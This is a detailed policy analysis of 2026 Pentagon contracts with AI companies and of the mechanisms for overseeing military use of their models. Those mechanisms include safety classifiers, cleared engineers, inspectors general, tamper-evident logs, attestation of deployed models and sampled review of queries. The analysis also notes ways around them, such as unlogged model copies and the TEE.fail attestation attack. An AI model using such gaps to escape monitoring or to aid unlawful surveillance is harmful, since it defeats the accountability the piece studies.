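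The ruling may not last. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample. As of 20 November, the request was still pending and the two sides hadn't settled.

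The government appealed Lin's March injunction in April, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, Axios expected the government to appeal her August ruling too.

### Google's bargaining position

Anthropic estimated that the full set of penalties could cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

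The company prepared these estimates to persuade a judge and calculated them as if all the penalties would stand. Lin struck down the broadest penalties. But the customers' reaction shows that a designation can do damage well before any court decides whether it is lawful.

Losing the Gemini contract alone would hardly hurt Google. The ceiling on its July 2025 agreement is less than 0.1% of Alphabet's 2024 revenue of roughly $350 billion. A designation could cost Google far more because it shares the Pentagon's main cloud contract, which has a $9 billion ceiling, with three other companies. It also sells software to many military contractors.

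The Pentagon has made each AI supplier easier to replace, and by September it had moved most of its classified work off Claude. If Google stopped supplying Gemini, the military could turn to OpenAI, SpaceX or other companies it already has agreements with. No public evidence shows that any classified operation depends on Gemini, so a threat to withdraw it might not worry the Pentagon.

Google keeps some leverage even though the Pentagon has several suppliers. Gemini is already available to most military staff through GenAI.mil. Excluding Google after Anthropic would leave the Pentagon with fewer leading developers to choose from, and replacing a cloud provider is harder than replacing a model. The government's behaviour also suggests that a supplier with an unusually good product keeps some influence. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, began deploying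 Anthropic's Mythos model within weeks of the designation.

Google would have more influence if other suppliers asked for the same limits, because the Pentagon couldn't then switch to one that didn't. Competitors can break antitrust law by agreeing on the terms they will offer a customer, but each company could decide separately to publish the limits it wanted, and the others could follow.

The best time for Google to ask for a binding limit or a right to leave is before it signs again. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement was for two years. If Google's agreement has the same term and the April deal is part of it, both will expire in July 2027. Google could then make either demand a condition of renewal and, if the Pentagon refused, let the contract end, as it did with Project Maven.

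## OpenAI's attempt to keep oversight on classified networks

OpenAI signed an agreement for classified networks on 27 February 2026, two months before Google and after three days of negotiation. Like Google, it agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. But it said it could still enforce three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. It also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every other AI company, so Google might have been able to get them too.

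OpenAI published *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) the next day and updated it on 2 March. The document quotes several clauses of the contract and describes other protections in the company's own words. OpenAI relies on a cloud-only service, safeguards it controls, staff with security clearances, and clauses that cite existing law.

### Deployment only through the cloud

OpenAI agreed to run its models in data centres, not on "edge" devices such as drones and aircraft. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board, so a cloud service can't power one. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) adds that a cloud system is easier to control or cut off if something goes wrong.

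OpenAI's argument covers only the last stage of an attack. *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026) cites an unnamed source who told The Verge that much of the identification and tracking before a strike happens in the cloud. The source said mass surveillance also happens there, because it involves too much data to run anywhere else. The planning office that approved 40 targets in a few minutes and the analyst who searched for the Ohio protesters could both have used a cloud model.

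How much a cloud service helps OpenAI also depends on who operates it. In March the company arranged to sell its models for classified and unclassified government work through Amazon's cloud unit, according to Reuters' *OpenAI to sell AI to US agencies through Amazon cloud unit* (2026), so Amazon employees with security clearances may run some of the machines. Cloud deployment can give OpenAI visibility and technical control, but only if the contract lets OpenAI read the logs and change the software.

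### A "safety stack" that OpenAI controls

OpenAI calls its layers of safeguards a "safety stack" and says it keeps "full discretion" over them. They include classifiers, small models that screen a larger model's inputs and outputs. OpenAI says running and updating the classifiers will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines.

According to *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026), Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told employees on the day of the signing that OpenAI would decide which models to deploy and where. He also said that if a model refused a task, the government would not force OpenAI to make it comply.

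If these descriptions are accurate, the safety stack gives OpenAI technical control and perhaps visibility. A classifier could block the protest query before the analyst got an answer. But OpenAI hasn't explained who reads the classifiers' results. Anthropic couldn't see the results of its own monitoring tool on classified networks. If OpenAI has the same problem, its classifier might stop the protest query without anyone at the company learning that the analyst had tried it. It's also unclear how much of the system existed when OpenAI described it, since Fortune (2026) wrote in early March that the company "plans to build" the technical systems.

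Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, argued that technical controls are often more reliable than contract clauses. She has a good point, because a filter can prevent harm that a lawsuit could only address afterwards. She also wrote that the Pentagon had told OpenAI to "refuse whatever requests you want", as long as the company didn't try to govern operations through usage policies. That is hard to reconcile with the draft in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI for models with "minimal refusal rates", even if OpenAI rejected the phrase, as it says it did.

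The filters could also conflict with the lawful-use clause. Tillipman (2026), a specialist in procurement law, asks in *Military AI Policy by Contract* which term would prevail if the safety stack blocked a lawful use. She thinks the stack may be OpenAI's most meaningful protection, but points out that the Pentagon's January memo demanded models free from usage policy constraints, which could include technical constraints.

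Altman seemed to expect some friction, telling staff that having the best models would encourage the government to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". In the same meeting he said, "You do not get to make operational decisions," according to NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*. The two remarks are compatible if a filter only limits what OpenAI's product will do. But if troops depend on the product, the Pentagon may see a blocked request as interference in an operation.

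The D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic in September made OpenAI's position riskier, because the court treated restrictions trained into a model as a possible way to "deny" the Pentagon use of that model. OpenAI could reply that the Pentagon accepted its safeguards in advance, but proving this would require contract wording that OpenAI hasn't published.

### Clauses that cite existing law

The published clauses on weapons and surveillance could give OpenAI a legal claim. The weapons clause uses "will not", which is firmer than the "should not" in Google's agreement. It bars the Pentagon from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control, and Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve every attack.

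For intelligence work, the contract requires the Pentagon to handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, FISA and other authorities. It also forbids "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told The Verge that words like "unconstrained" do not amount to a complete ban. She said such wording lets executives avoid lying to their employees if the Pentagon lawfully uses the model without the executives knowing. Google's employees also warned that their company wouldn't know about some uses.

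The Pentagon has to obey these laws anyway, but citing them in the contract might turn a violation into a breach that OpenAI could act on. OpenAI's 2025 award was an "other transaction" agreement, according to DefenseScoop, so its right to terminate depends largely on what the two sides negotiated. OpenAI is therefore too confident when it says it could terminate after a breach, "as with any contract".

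Termination would also come after the misuse. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used government powers to keep Claude running if Anthropic had told the military to stop using it. A supplier might therefore be unable to withdraw its model during a war.

OpenAI also claims that its contract locks in current standards. It says the agreement refers to the surveillance and weapons laws and policies "as they exist today", so the Pentagon must keep to them even if the rules later change. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue that the published wording doesn't achieve this. They rely partly on *United States v. Winstar* (1996), in which savings banks had agreed with regulators to follow "all applicable statutes". The banks still had to obey laws that Congress passed later.

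That precedent hurts OpenAI's case less than it seems to, because although a contract can't stop Congress from changing the law, the Pentagon could still promise to keep one supplier's model within the old rules. Howard and Versweyveld are more persuasive on whether it made that promise. The contract gives a date for Directive 3000.09 but only describes what the directive requires, and it refers to "applicable law" and "Department policy" without a date. Mulligan said OpenAI "intended" the contract to refer to the law at the time of signing, but a court would look first at the words both sides agreed on.

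OpenAI's claim became more important in June, when President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. Even if the contract preserves the 2023 version, the sentence that cites it is about testing weapons before deployment and wouldn't require an officer to spend more than four seconds on each target.

### The March amendment on surveillance

The deal provoked a backlash from employees and users. Altman admitted the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy" and asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, to rework it. Under the new wording, the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon also "understands" this to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including with "commercially acquired" personal information.

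Those last words filled a large gap in the original contract. It mentioned only "private information", which would have left out location and browsing data bought from brokers, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A Pentagon official told Axios that the addition showed the dispute was "never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place".

On an ordinary reading, the amendment forbids the protest query even though the analyst's agency bought the phone records. This goes further than current law. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, called it a new and needed restriction, if the Pentagon applies it in good faith. In comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, Carson then imagined how an "evil" Pentagon lawyer would get around it:

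- **Surveillance.** FISA uses the word for intercepting communications, and the amendment cites FISA. The lawyer could say that searching purchased data is only analysis.
- **Tracking and monitoring.** Both words suggest following someone over time. A single question about who had a certain phone on a certain street in Tulsa on 2 March might count as neither.
- **"The Department understands".** The lawyer could argue that this is weaker than a plain statement that the contract prohibits something.

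Carson's Tulsa question is almost the same as the analyst's first step, finding the phones at the protest. The next step would be harder to excuse, because finding out where each phone is overnight requires tracking it over time. Carson was blunter with The Intercept, saying of OpenAI's wording that "the lawyers know that this is no guardrail at all". He isn't a neutral critic, since he co-founded a super PAC that Anthropic partly funds, but his argument is based on wording that anyone can check.

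Other critics focused on the word "intentionally", which a former Pentagon official who worked on military AI called a "get out of jail free card". The word would do little to excuse the protest query, because the analyst deliberately asked about people in Ohio. But if an office used the model to summarise a million foreign messages and got back detailed information about the Americans who had written some of them, it could say it had never meant to monitor those Americans. Tillipman thinks the qualifier might "swallow the prohibition" unless the contract defines domestic surveillance to include such foreseeable results.

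OpenAI also says the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, will not use the service without a new agreement. Carson doubts that the contract contains this term, because it would keep the model out of urgent intelligence work on Iran. Even if the contract does, combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations, have their own intelligence analysts, who might still have access.

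The public can't settle these arguments, because OpenAI has published only excerpts of its contract. Mulligan promised a fuller explanation, then told one critic, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you." Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, told The Intercept that only releasing the contract would clarify matters. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI found it understandable that a defence contractor might not be allowed to publish the full text. He said the amendment significantly improved the contract's terms on surveillance, but not on weapons.

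It is also unclear when or in what form the amendment took effect. Axios' sources said on 3 March that the two sides had not formally signed it, and the classified contract document The Intercept later obtained is dated 27 February. In September, OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the company's three red lines were "reflected in our signed agreement", but didn't supply the text.

If the amendment is in force, it may also strengthen OpenAI's technical control. Mowshowitz reports that negotiators believe a company that has agreed to all lawful uses can't design its filters to refuse lawful requests. An explicit ban on surveillance with purchased data would give OpenAI a contractual reason to block the protest query, which would be safer than relying on its own policy.

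### Cleared engineers and researchers

OpenAI promised to send cleared engineers to help the government, with cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". (Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems behave as people intend.) The February contract document obtained by The Intercept confirms the engineers' role. They are to help government employees set up and use the system, and may go to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands.

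The same document has a section headed "System Oversight", but the government redacted all of the section's text. The section might let OpenAI's staff search the logs for misuse, or it might describe how the Pentagon itself will supervise the system.

Suppose an OpenAI engineer fixing a fault at a combatant command notices the protest query. The engineer could report it only to colleagues with the right clearance and a need to know. OpenAI's cleared safety researchers could be those colleagues, which would be an advantage over a company that has none, but only if the Pentagon accepted that investigating misuse is part of their job. OpenAI says these researchers will "help improve systems over time", which sounds closer to product development than to auditing.

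The researchers would then have to persuade executives, some of whom might not have clearance. They could perhaps say that someone had crossed a red line, but not which office it was or what the query said. Altman would have to decide whether to confront the Pentagon, or even end the contract, without knowing what had happened.

Anthropic's experience suggests that a company may never learn what its embedded engineers know. Mowshowitz, drawing partly on private sources, wrote in March that Anthropic's engineers on classified networks could monitor queries, but Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit in April that it had no direct visibility into the Pentagon's use of Claude. The court filing is the stronger evidence, but both accounts could be true if the engineers saw queries while working under the Pentagon's supervision and couldn't pass them on.

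The engineers' main job is to assist the military. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in warfare, told The Intercept that the contracts have engineers "working in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. Engineers who spend months helping an office produce target lists need that office's cooperation and may come to share its goals. They would also be reviewing their own work. Still, an officer might hesitate to make an obviously forbidden request with an OpenAI employee in the room.

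OpenAI would also have far too few engineers to watch everyone. The Pentagon has more than 2 million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian employees, according to The Intercept. Embedded staff therefore give OpenAI some chance of seeing how its models are used in the offices where they work. They add technical control only if they can change or suspend the service. Their presence doesn't create a legal claim, though they might find evidence for one.

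### How the terms compare with Google's and xAI's

| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the terms | Excerpts and descriptions from the company, plus redacted contract papers | Mainly one person's account to The Information |
| Permitted use | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Domestic surveillance | "Shall not be intentionally used" for it, including with purchased data | "Should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance |
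| Autonomous weapons | "Will not" direct them independently where existing rules require human control | "Should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight and control |
| Safety filters | The company says it has full discretion | The company must help adjust them at the government's request |
| Where the model runs | Cloud only | Unknown |
| Cleared staff | Engineers and safety researchers | Unknown |
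| Operational decisions | No say, according to Altman | No right "to control or veto" lawful ones |
| Response to a breach | The company says it could terminate | Unknown |

OpenAI's terms look better than Google's on surveillance and much better on filters, but the comparison somewhat favors OpenAI because it chose which clauses to publish, while Google's terms come from a leak. Google may have unreported provisions for security-cleared staff, access to logs or a right to terminate. The Intercept found no "System Oversight" section in the Google or xAI documents, but those documents did not include either company's classified amendment.

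Even less is known about xAI's terms. Bloomberg reported in February that xAI had a deal to run its Grok chatbot on the Pentagon's classified cloud, and the company gave The Intercept no comment on its contract. Altman told his staff that at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, would effectively tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." That is a rival's guess, not evidence of what xAI signed. If he is right, an analyst whose protest query was blocked by OpenAI's filters might be able to ask Grok instead.

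## Oversight by Congress, inspectors and outside auditors

OpenAI's cleared engineers might come across the protest query while fixing a fault, and Google may have nobody on the network. But the query probably leaves a record on a government computer, and some officials outside the analyst's office have the right to read such records. If one of them could find the query, judge it and end the search, Google's inability to do so would matter much less.

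| Body | Access to classified records | Power to stop a use | Present condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's operational testing office | Tests of the systems it oversees, but not their daily use | Can report that a system is unfit | Half its former staff |
| Military lawyers | Whatever their commanders bring to them | Advice only | Top Army and Air Force lawyers dismissed in 2025 |
| Pentagon inspector general | Almost everything, unless the defense secretary blocks an inquiry | Recommendations only | Previous inspector general dismissed in 2025 |
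| Armed services and intelligence committees | Briefings and reports that the executive branch supplies, plus subpoenas | New laws and funding cuts | Little information about the AI contracts |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | Applications and compliance reports under FISA | Can refuse or restrict surveillance | No role when agencies buy data |

### Testers, lawyers and inspectors inside the Pentagon

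The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether major weapons systems work in realistic conditions. It could test the officer who approves a target every four seconds, for example by adding a school to a practice list and seeing whether the officer notices. It wouldn't find the protest query, because it doesn't monitor how people use systems after testing them.

Toh and Ayoub report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth halved the office's staff and ended all its contractor support. The office oversees 268 weapons systems, some of which rely heavily on AI. This year's Pentagon budget request would also cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. It's unclear whether the office oversees any system that uses Gemini.

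The Pentagon has also said little about how it tested the models it was buying. For *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, DefenseScoop asked the Pentagon's AI office how it had vetted the four companies' models before the July 2025 awards. An official replied that the department would assess risks during the prototype work and was "exercising risk management practices", then declined to elaborate. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, said the official should simply have promised to work with the companies on testing.

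Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute was more critical, telling DefenseScoop that proper testing usually takes much longer than the Pentagon took to make the awards, and that independent assessment has always been a core requirement for safety-critical military systems. The Pentagon could fairly answer that these were prototype agreements, so testing could follow the award. Evidence in Anthropic's lawsuit showed that the Pentagon does test new models before using them. But those tests measure whether a model performs well enough for its users, who have no particular reason to check whether it makes profiling too easy.

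In 2021 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, tried to check its vendors by giving them worksheets about how their AI systems met the Pentagon's ethical principles. The unit's own review a year later, which Toh and Ayoub cite, found that contractors often left out even basic details of how their algorithms worked. The Pentagon lacked "appropriate personnel or tools" to check the answers and depended on vendors to monitor themselves. The unit removed the guidelines from its website in 2025.

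That review is four years old and predates the Gemini agreement, but the Pentagon still relies on suppliers. It has used Scale AI, one of its language model vendors, to develop a framework for testing such models.

Staff who study civilian deaths could discover that Gemini had wrongly put a school on a target list. But in early 2025 the Pentagon moved to close its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, even though Congress had required such a centre. According to Toh and Ayoub, the Pentagon's framework for investigating civilian harm doesn't address AI-assisted decisions. An investigator could therefore establish that aircraft had hit a school without asking why the software had suggested it as a target.

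Military lawyers are closer to the decisions. A lawyer at the planning office could see the target list before the strike and tell the commander that four seconds per building was too little time. But the commander can reject the advice, and lawyers see only what people bring them. In February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he didn't want lawyers to be roadblocks to the president's orders. Lower-ranking lawyers may still give blunt advice, but they have more reason to worry about the consequences.

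The Pentagon's inspector general has the best access of anyone in the department. The Inspector General Act of 1978 entitles the office to the department's records and lets it subpoena documents from contractors, so it could request the analyst's queries and Google's record of any filter changes. The secretary may block an inquiry into sensitive operations or intelligence, but must give Congress the reasons.

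The office has examined both technology and senior officials. Its 2022 audit of an Army headset programme worth up to $22 billion found that officials had never defined basic measures of whether soldiers would accept the headset, according to Toh and Ayoub. In December 2025 the office found that Hegseth had broken Pentagon policy by using Signal on his own phone to send details of a planned strike in Yemen. Hegseth declined to be interviewed and stayed in his job.

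An inspector general could detect the protest query and show that it broke a rule, but could only recommend that the Pentagon stop. The inspector general would also need a reason to look. President Trump dismissed the previous inspector general, Robert Storch, in January 2025, along with more than a dozen at other agencies. That September, Hegseth told senior officers there would be "no more anonymous complaints". A junior analyst who had seen the list of protesters might therefore keep quiet.

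### Congress and the surveillance court

By law, the president must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities and promptly report illegal ones. The Pentagon must also notify the armed services committees of sensitive military operations, generally within 48 hours. Congress would not reliably learn of the protest query under either requirement, because one analyst's search is a small matter and an agency whose lawyers consider purchased data lawful would see nothing illegal to report.

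Members of Congress often don't know what to ask for. Even Senator Warren, who sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee, complained of getting almost no details about the AI contracts. Under President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, agencies had to keep an inventory of high-impact uses but didn't have to give it to Congress, as Toh and Ayoub point out. Agencies' AI chiefs could also waive the memorandum's safeguards for a year at a time and renew the waivers indefinitely.

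Toh and Ayoub add that Congress has little incentive to challenge the executive branch over war and intelligence, and often lacks the expertise to do so. It closed its own technology research office in 1995, so members now rely heavily on industry for technical advice. The two researchers propose a new group of in-house experts. They also propose that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, review how the Pentagon protects privacy when it uses AI.

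Congress may be less passive now. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between lawmakers and the Pentagon. The Democratic majority in the new Congress will also be freer to hold hearings and issue subpoenas.

Congress can end a programme it knows about. In 2003 it cut off money for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search for terrorists in huge collections of personal records, after newspapers and civil liberties groups warned about it. However, parts of the work reportedly continued at the National Security Agency (NSA) under other names. Cutting funds is also too broad a response to a single misuse, because it would take Gemini away from the translators as well as the analyst.

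The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court can act more precisely. In 2009 the government admitted to the court that the NSA had been searching Americans' phone records in ways the court hadn't allowed. For several months afterwards, Judge Reggie Walton made the agency get the court's approval for nearly every search. This meets all three parts of the test, because the court detected a breach, had clear orders to measure it against and could restrict the searches. However, it detected the breach only because the government reported it.

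The same court couldn't do this for the Ohio protesters, because FISA mostly doesn't cover purchased data. The court also has no authority over target lists, and other courts almost never examine how the military conducts a war.

### What the defence bill would change

Congress sets rules for the Pentagon each year in the National Defense Authorization Act. The House Armed Services Committee approved its fiscal 2027 version on 4 June, after debates about the Iran war and Pentagon purchasing, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The Senate committee finished its version on 10 June.

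The Senate text has the more detailed rules on military AI that are publicly known. The Arms Control Association reports that it closely follows a bill from two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. The text also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, so its supporters aren't trying to keep the technology out of the military. Its main requirements are that:

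- people can supervise a system, intervene and shut it down
- the system gives its operators enough data to monitor it and keeps records of how it selected targets
- the operational testing office checks that it works against an enemy who adapts
- the Pentagon keeps a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses
- nobody uses AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon

These rules would improve detection most. An inspector could open the records of the 40 buildings and see both Gemini's reasons and what the officer clicked. Showing a breach would be harder, because the bill keeps the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", though it adds detail about what a system must allow people to do. The shutdown requirement gives only a system's operators the power to stop it. The bill also relies on the testing office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut.

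The Senate text would do less for the protesters because it is less specific about domestic surveillance than rival bills from other Democratic senators. It would also still allow people to use AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons, which a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid.

By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill, but in the Senate only the committee had approved one (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). On 22 October the Center for American Progress was still urging lawmakers to include strong safeguards, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026). The bill remained unfinished in mid-November. The two chambers have to agree on one text, so the Senate's AI rules could change or be dropped before the bill becomes law. The only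 related requirement already in force dates from 2025 and makes the Pentagon report waivers of Directive 3000.09 to Congress.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to write into law its "five-second rule", which sets a minimum time for considering a target. Anyone with the system's timestamps could check compliance, and the software could enforce the rule by keeping the "approve" button inactive for five seconds.

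But the rule would barely affect the planning office. At four seconds each, the officer approves 40 buildings in 2 minutes 40 seconds, and at five seconds each, in 3 minutes 20 seconds. The extra 40 seconds might interrupt a habit of automatic clicking, but nobody can weigh drone footage and an informant's report in five seconds. Requiring the officer to open the evidence for each building would be slower and harder to enforce, but closer to what people mean by human judgement.

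The group also wants Congress to verify AI systems thoroughly before the Pentagon awards a contract, Axios reports. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, is pushing for better testing before deployment and more openness about AI companies' dealings with the Pentagon. Senator Peter Welch has proposed a bill that would require the Pentagon to report on risks every year.

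Testing before the contract award would have given the Pentagon a clearer answer to DefenseScoop's questions. Tests can show that a model misidentifies buildings or readily profiles protesters, but not what an analyst will ask it a year later, and each new version of Gemini would have to be tested again. Disclosure might help more with overseeing surveillance. If the Pentagon had to publish even a short description of each high-impact use, as Toh and Ayoub recommend, Congress and the protesters' lawyers could see an entry such as "analysis of commercial location data" and know where to start asking questions.

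### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies, including Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent committee of its board. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary, and that Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

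The White House announced a timetable on 3 December. By the end of the year, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a plan for its safety controls. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then (quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post). But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

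The commitments, as reported in the news, don't mention government customers or classified networks. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes passages saying that internal controls are to monitor a model's "capabilities and alignment" during "training and deployment". Running Gemini on a classified network is deployment, so one could read the accord as covering it.

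Even on that reading, the accord lists only cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into computer systems in unintended ways. Gemini finding the protesters' homes when asked would be none of these. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls work "as intended", so Google could pass even if it never intended its controls to cover the Pentagon's queries.

The government is also unlikely to press for extending the audits. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations with Anthropic, is a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the dates with the companies, Stan reports. Google could still ask its auditor to examine the classified service. The auditor's staff would need clearances and the Pentagon's permission, but Google could at least have them review the contract's terms and its procedure for changing filters. If the Pentagon refused, the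 auditor could tell Google's board that nobody had checked that part of the business.

### Records that nobody can quietly change

An outside auditor would need trustworthy records, which the Pentagon can't always produce itself. Toh and Ayoub cite a September 2025 Army memo about "critical deficiencies" in an AI-enabled battlefield communications system. The system's "black box" design kept the Army from controlling what users could do or see. The Army said it had fixed the problems immediately.

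A tamper-evident log would make records harder to falsify. The software computes a short code, called a hash, from each request, its answer and the previous entry's hash. If someone later deletes the protest query, every hash after it stops matching. The network's operator gives an inspector the latest hash each day, and the inspector can later use it to check whether anyone has rewritten the log. A properly designed hash doesn't reveal the text, so Google or a court could keep a copy of the hash without learning any secrets.

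The method works well on the public internet. Web browsers such as Chrome require websites' security certificates to appear in public logs of this kind. In 2015 Google used the logs to discover that the security company Symantec had issued certificates for google.com without permission.

A log on a classified network could still be incomplete, because the hashes prove only that nobody has changed the entries. An office could send its queries through a copy of Gemini that doesn't log them. To prevent this, the Pentagon would have to route all requests through software that passes each one on only after recording it.

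The security objections are also serious. A full record of what intelligence analysts ask would be very valuable to a foreign spy, and even the number of entries could reveal that an operation was about to start. Keeping the log inside the network and releasing one hash at the same time every day would hide the number of entries from outsiders. Strict access rules would reduce the risk of a spy reading the log, but spies would still have a strong reason to try.

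Someone has to read a log to detect anything with it. The log is mainly useful for showing that a breach occurred. If an inspector later questioned the analyst, nobody could plausibly deny that the query happened.

### Proof that the deployed model is the tested one

A cleared inspector could also use hashes to check whether the Pentagon is running the version of Gemini that its testers approved. The inspector would compute the hash of the model's file on an air-gapped server and compare it with the hash of the tested file, without needing to take a copy of the model away. This matters to companies because they closely guard the numbers that make up their models. Anthropic told DefenseScoop in 2025 that it doesn't share them.

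A file on the disk may not be the one used to answer requests, though. Some chips can produce a signed statement of which software they have loaded, a technique called remote attestation. Apple has used it since 2024 for the servers that handle some of its AI requests. An iPhone sends data to one of these servers only if the signed statement shows that the server is running software on Apple's public list.

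The technique is weaker against anyone with physical access to the servers. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used inexpensive equipment attached to a server's memory to extract the secret keys that make such statements trustworthy. On a classified network, the Pentagon or its contractor controls the servers, and the auditor wants to check their conduct. Sealed hardware and surprise visits would make cheating harder, but military engineers would object that any extra device on a classified server is a possible way in for an enemy.

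The check would also have to cover the filters and standing instructions. An auditor would then notice if someone had removed the personal-data filter, and could ask for the written reason. The check wouldn't detect the protest query, since the approved version of Gemini might answer it. It could stop a use only if the hardware blocked unapproved versions, and the Pentagon would be very unlikely to accept that without an exception for urgent repairs.

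### Reading a sample of the requests

Cleared reviewers could read a sample of requests, even on a network too busy for them to read every one. Suppose users send Gemini a million requests a month and the reviewers read a random 1%. If the analyst needs 20 requests to identify the protesters, the reviewers have about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of seeing at least one. If software sends a separate request about each of 2,000 protesters, the reviewers will almost certainly see at least one, and should see about 20.

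Random sampling is therefore much better at catching mass surveillance than at catching a single search. But each of those 20 requests might look like routine analysis of one person's movements, so reviewers would need the right to see the account's other requests. An inspector general with access to risk scores like those that Claude Gov's monitoring tool produces could also start with the riskiest requests rather than a random sample.

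The government has shown that this kind of review can work on secret data. Justice Department lawyers check samples of the FBI's searches of messages collected under Section 702. In 2023, the government released a surveillance court opinion describing improper searches that these reviews had found, including searches for 133 people arrested during the protests of summer 2020. The reviewers had the records, and the FBI's rules were specific enough for them to identify violations. The FBI later tightened its system, and its searches for Americans fell sharply.

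However, the public learned about the searches almost three years after they happened. A sampled review of Gemini would probably be late too, and a late review can't protect people from an airstrike that has already happened. The main security objection is that each reviewer is one more person who could leak classified material. Placing the reviewers in the inspector general's office, whose staff already handle such material, would limit the added risk.

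### Reporting incidents without the details

Reviewers who found the protest query could tell Google about it without revealing operational details. A summary might read: "An intelligence office used a general-purpose model to identify people at a domestic protest. The inspector general found this inconsistent with the supplier's contract. The office has deleted the results." The Senate committee's proposed repository could supply such summaries, but its known provisions concern failures and unintended behaviour. A model that does what the analyst asks hasn't failed, so Congress would need to extend the provisions to cover misuse by people.

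Aviation has a somewhat encouraging precedent. Since 1976, pilots have confidentially reported their own mistakes to NASA, which publishes the lessons without names. The government also publishes yearly counts of its foreign surveillance targets, so it accepts that some figures about secret programmes are safe to release. The Pentagon could object that a report of repeated targeting errors would show an enemy how to fool the software. Delaying the report or leaving out the type of error would mostly answer that objection but make the report less useful.

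Summaries would give Google some of the visibility it lacks, and enough evidence to raise any misuse when the contract comes up for renewal. But they depend entirely on someone inside the government finding the misuse and describing it honestly.

The inspector general would need a new power to stop the search, which Congress could create or the Pentagon could accept in a contract. The inspector might be able to suspend one office's access to Gemini for a day while a senior official outside that office reviewed the case. Alex Turner's framework has a neutral auditor but lets the company decide whether to suspend access, which the Pentagon is much less likely to accept. Commanders would reasonably want an exemption for units in combat, since losing a tool during an operation could get people killed. That exemption would cover the planning office, so the power would protect the protesters in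 Ohio much better than the people in the 40 buildings.
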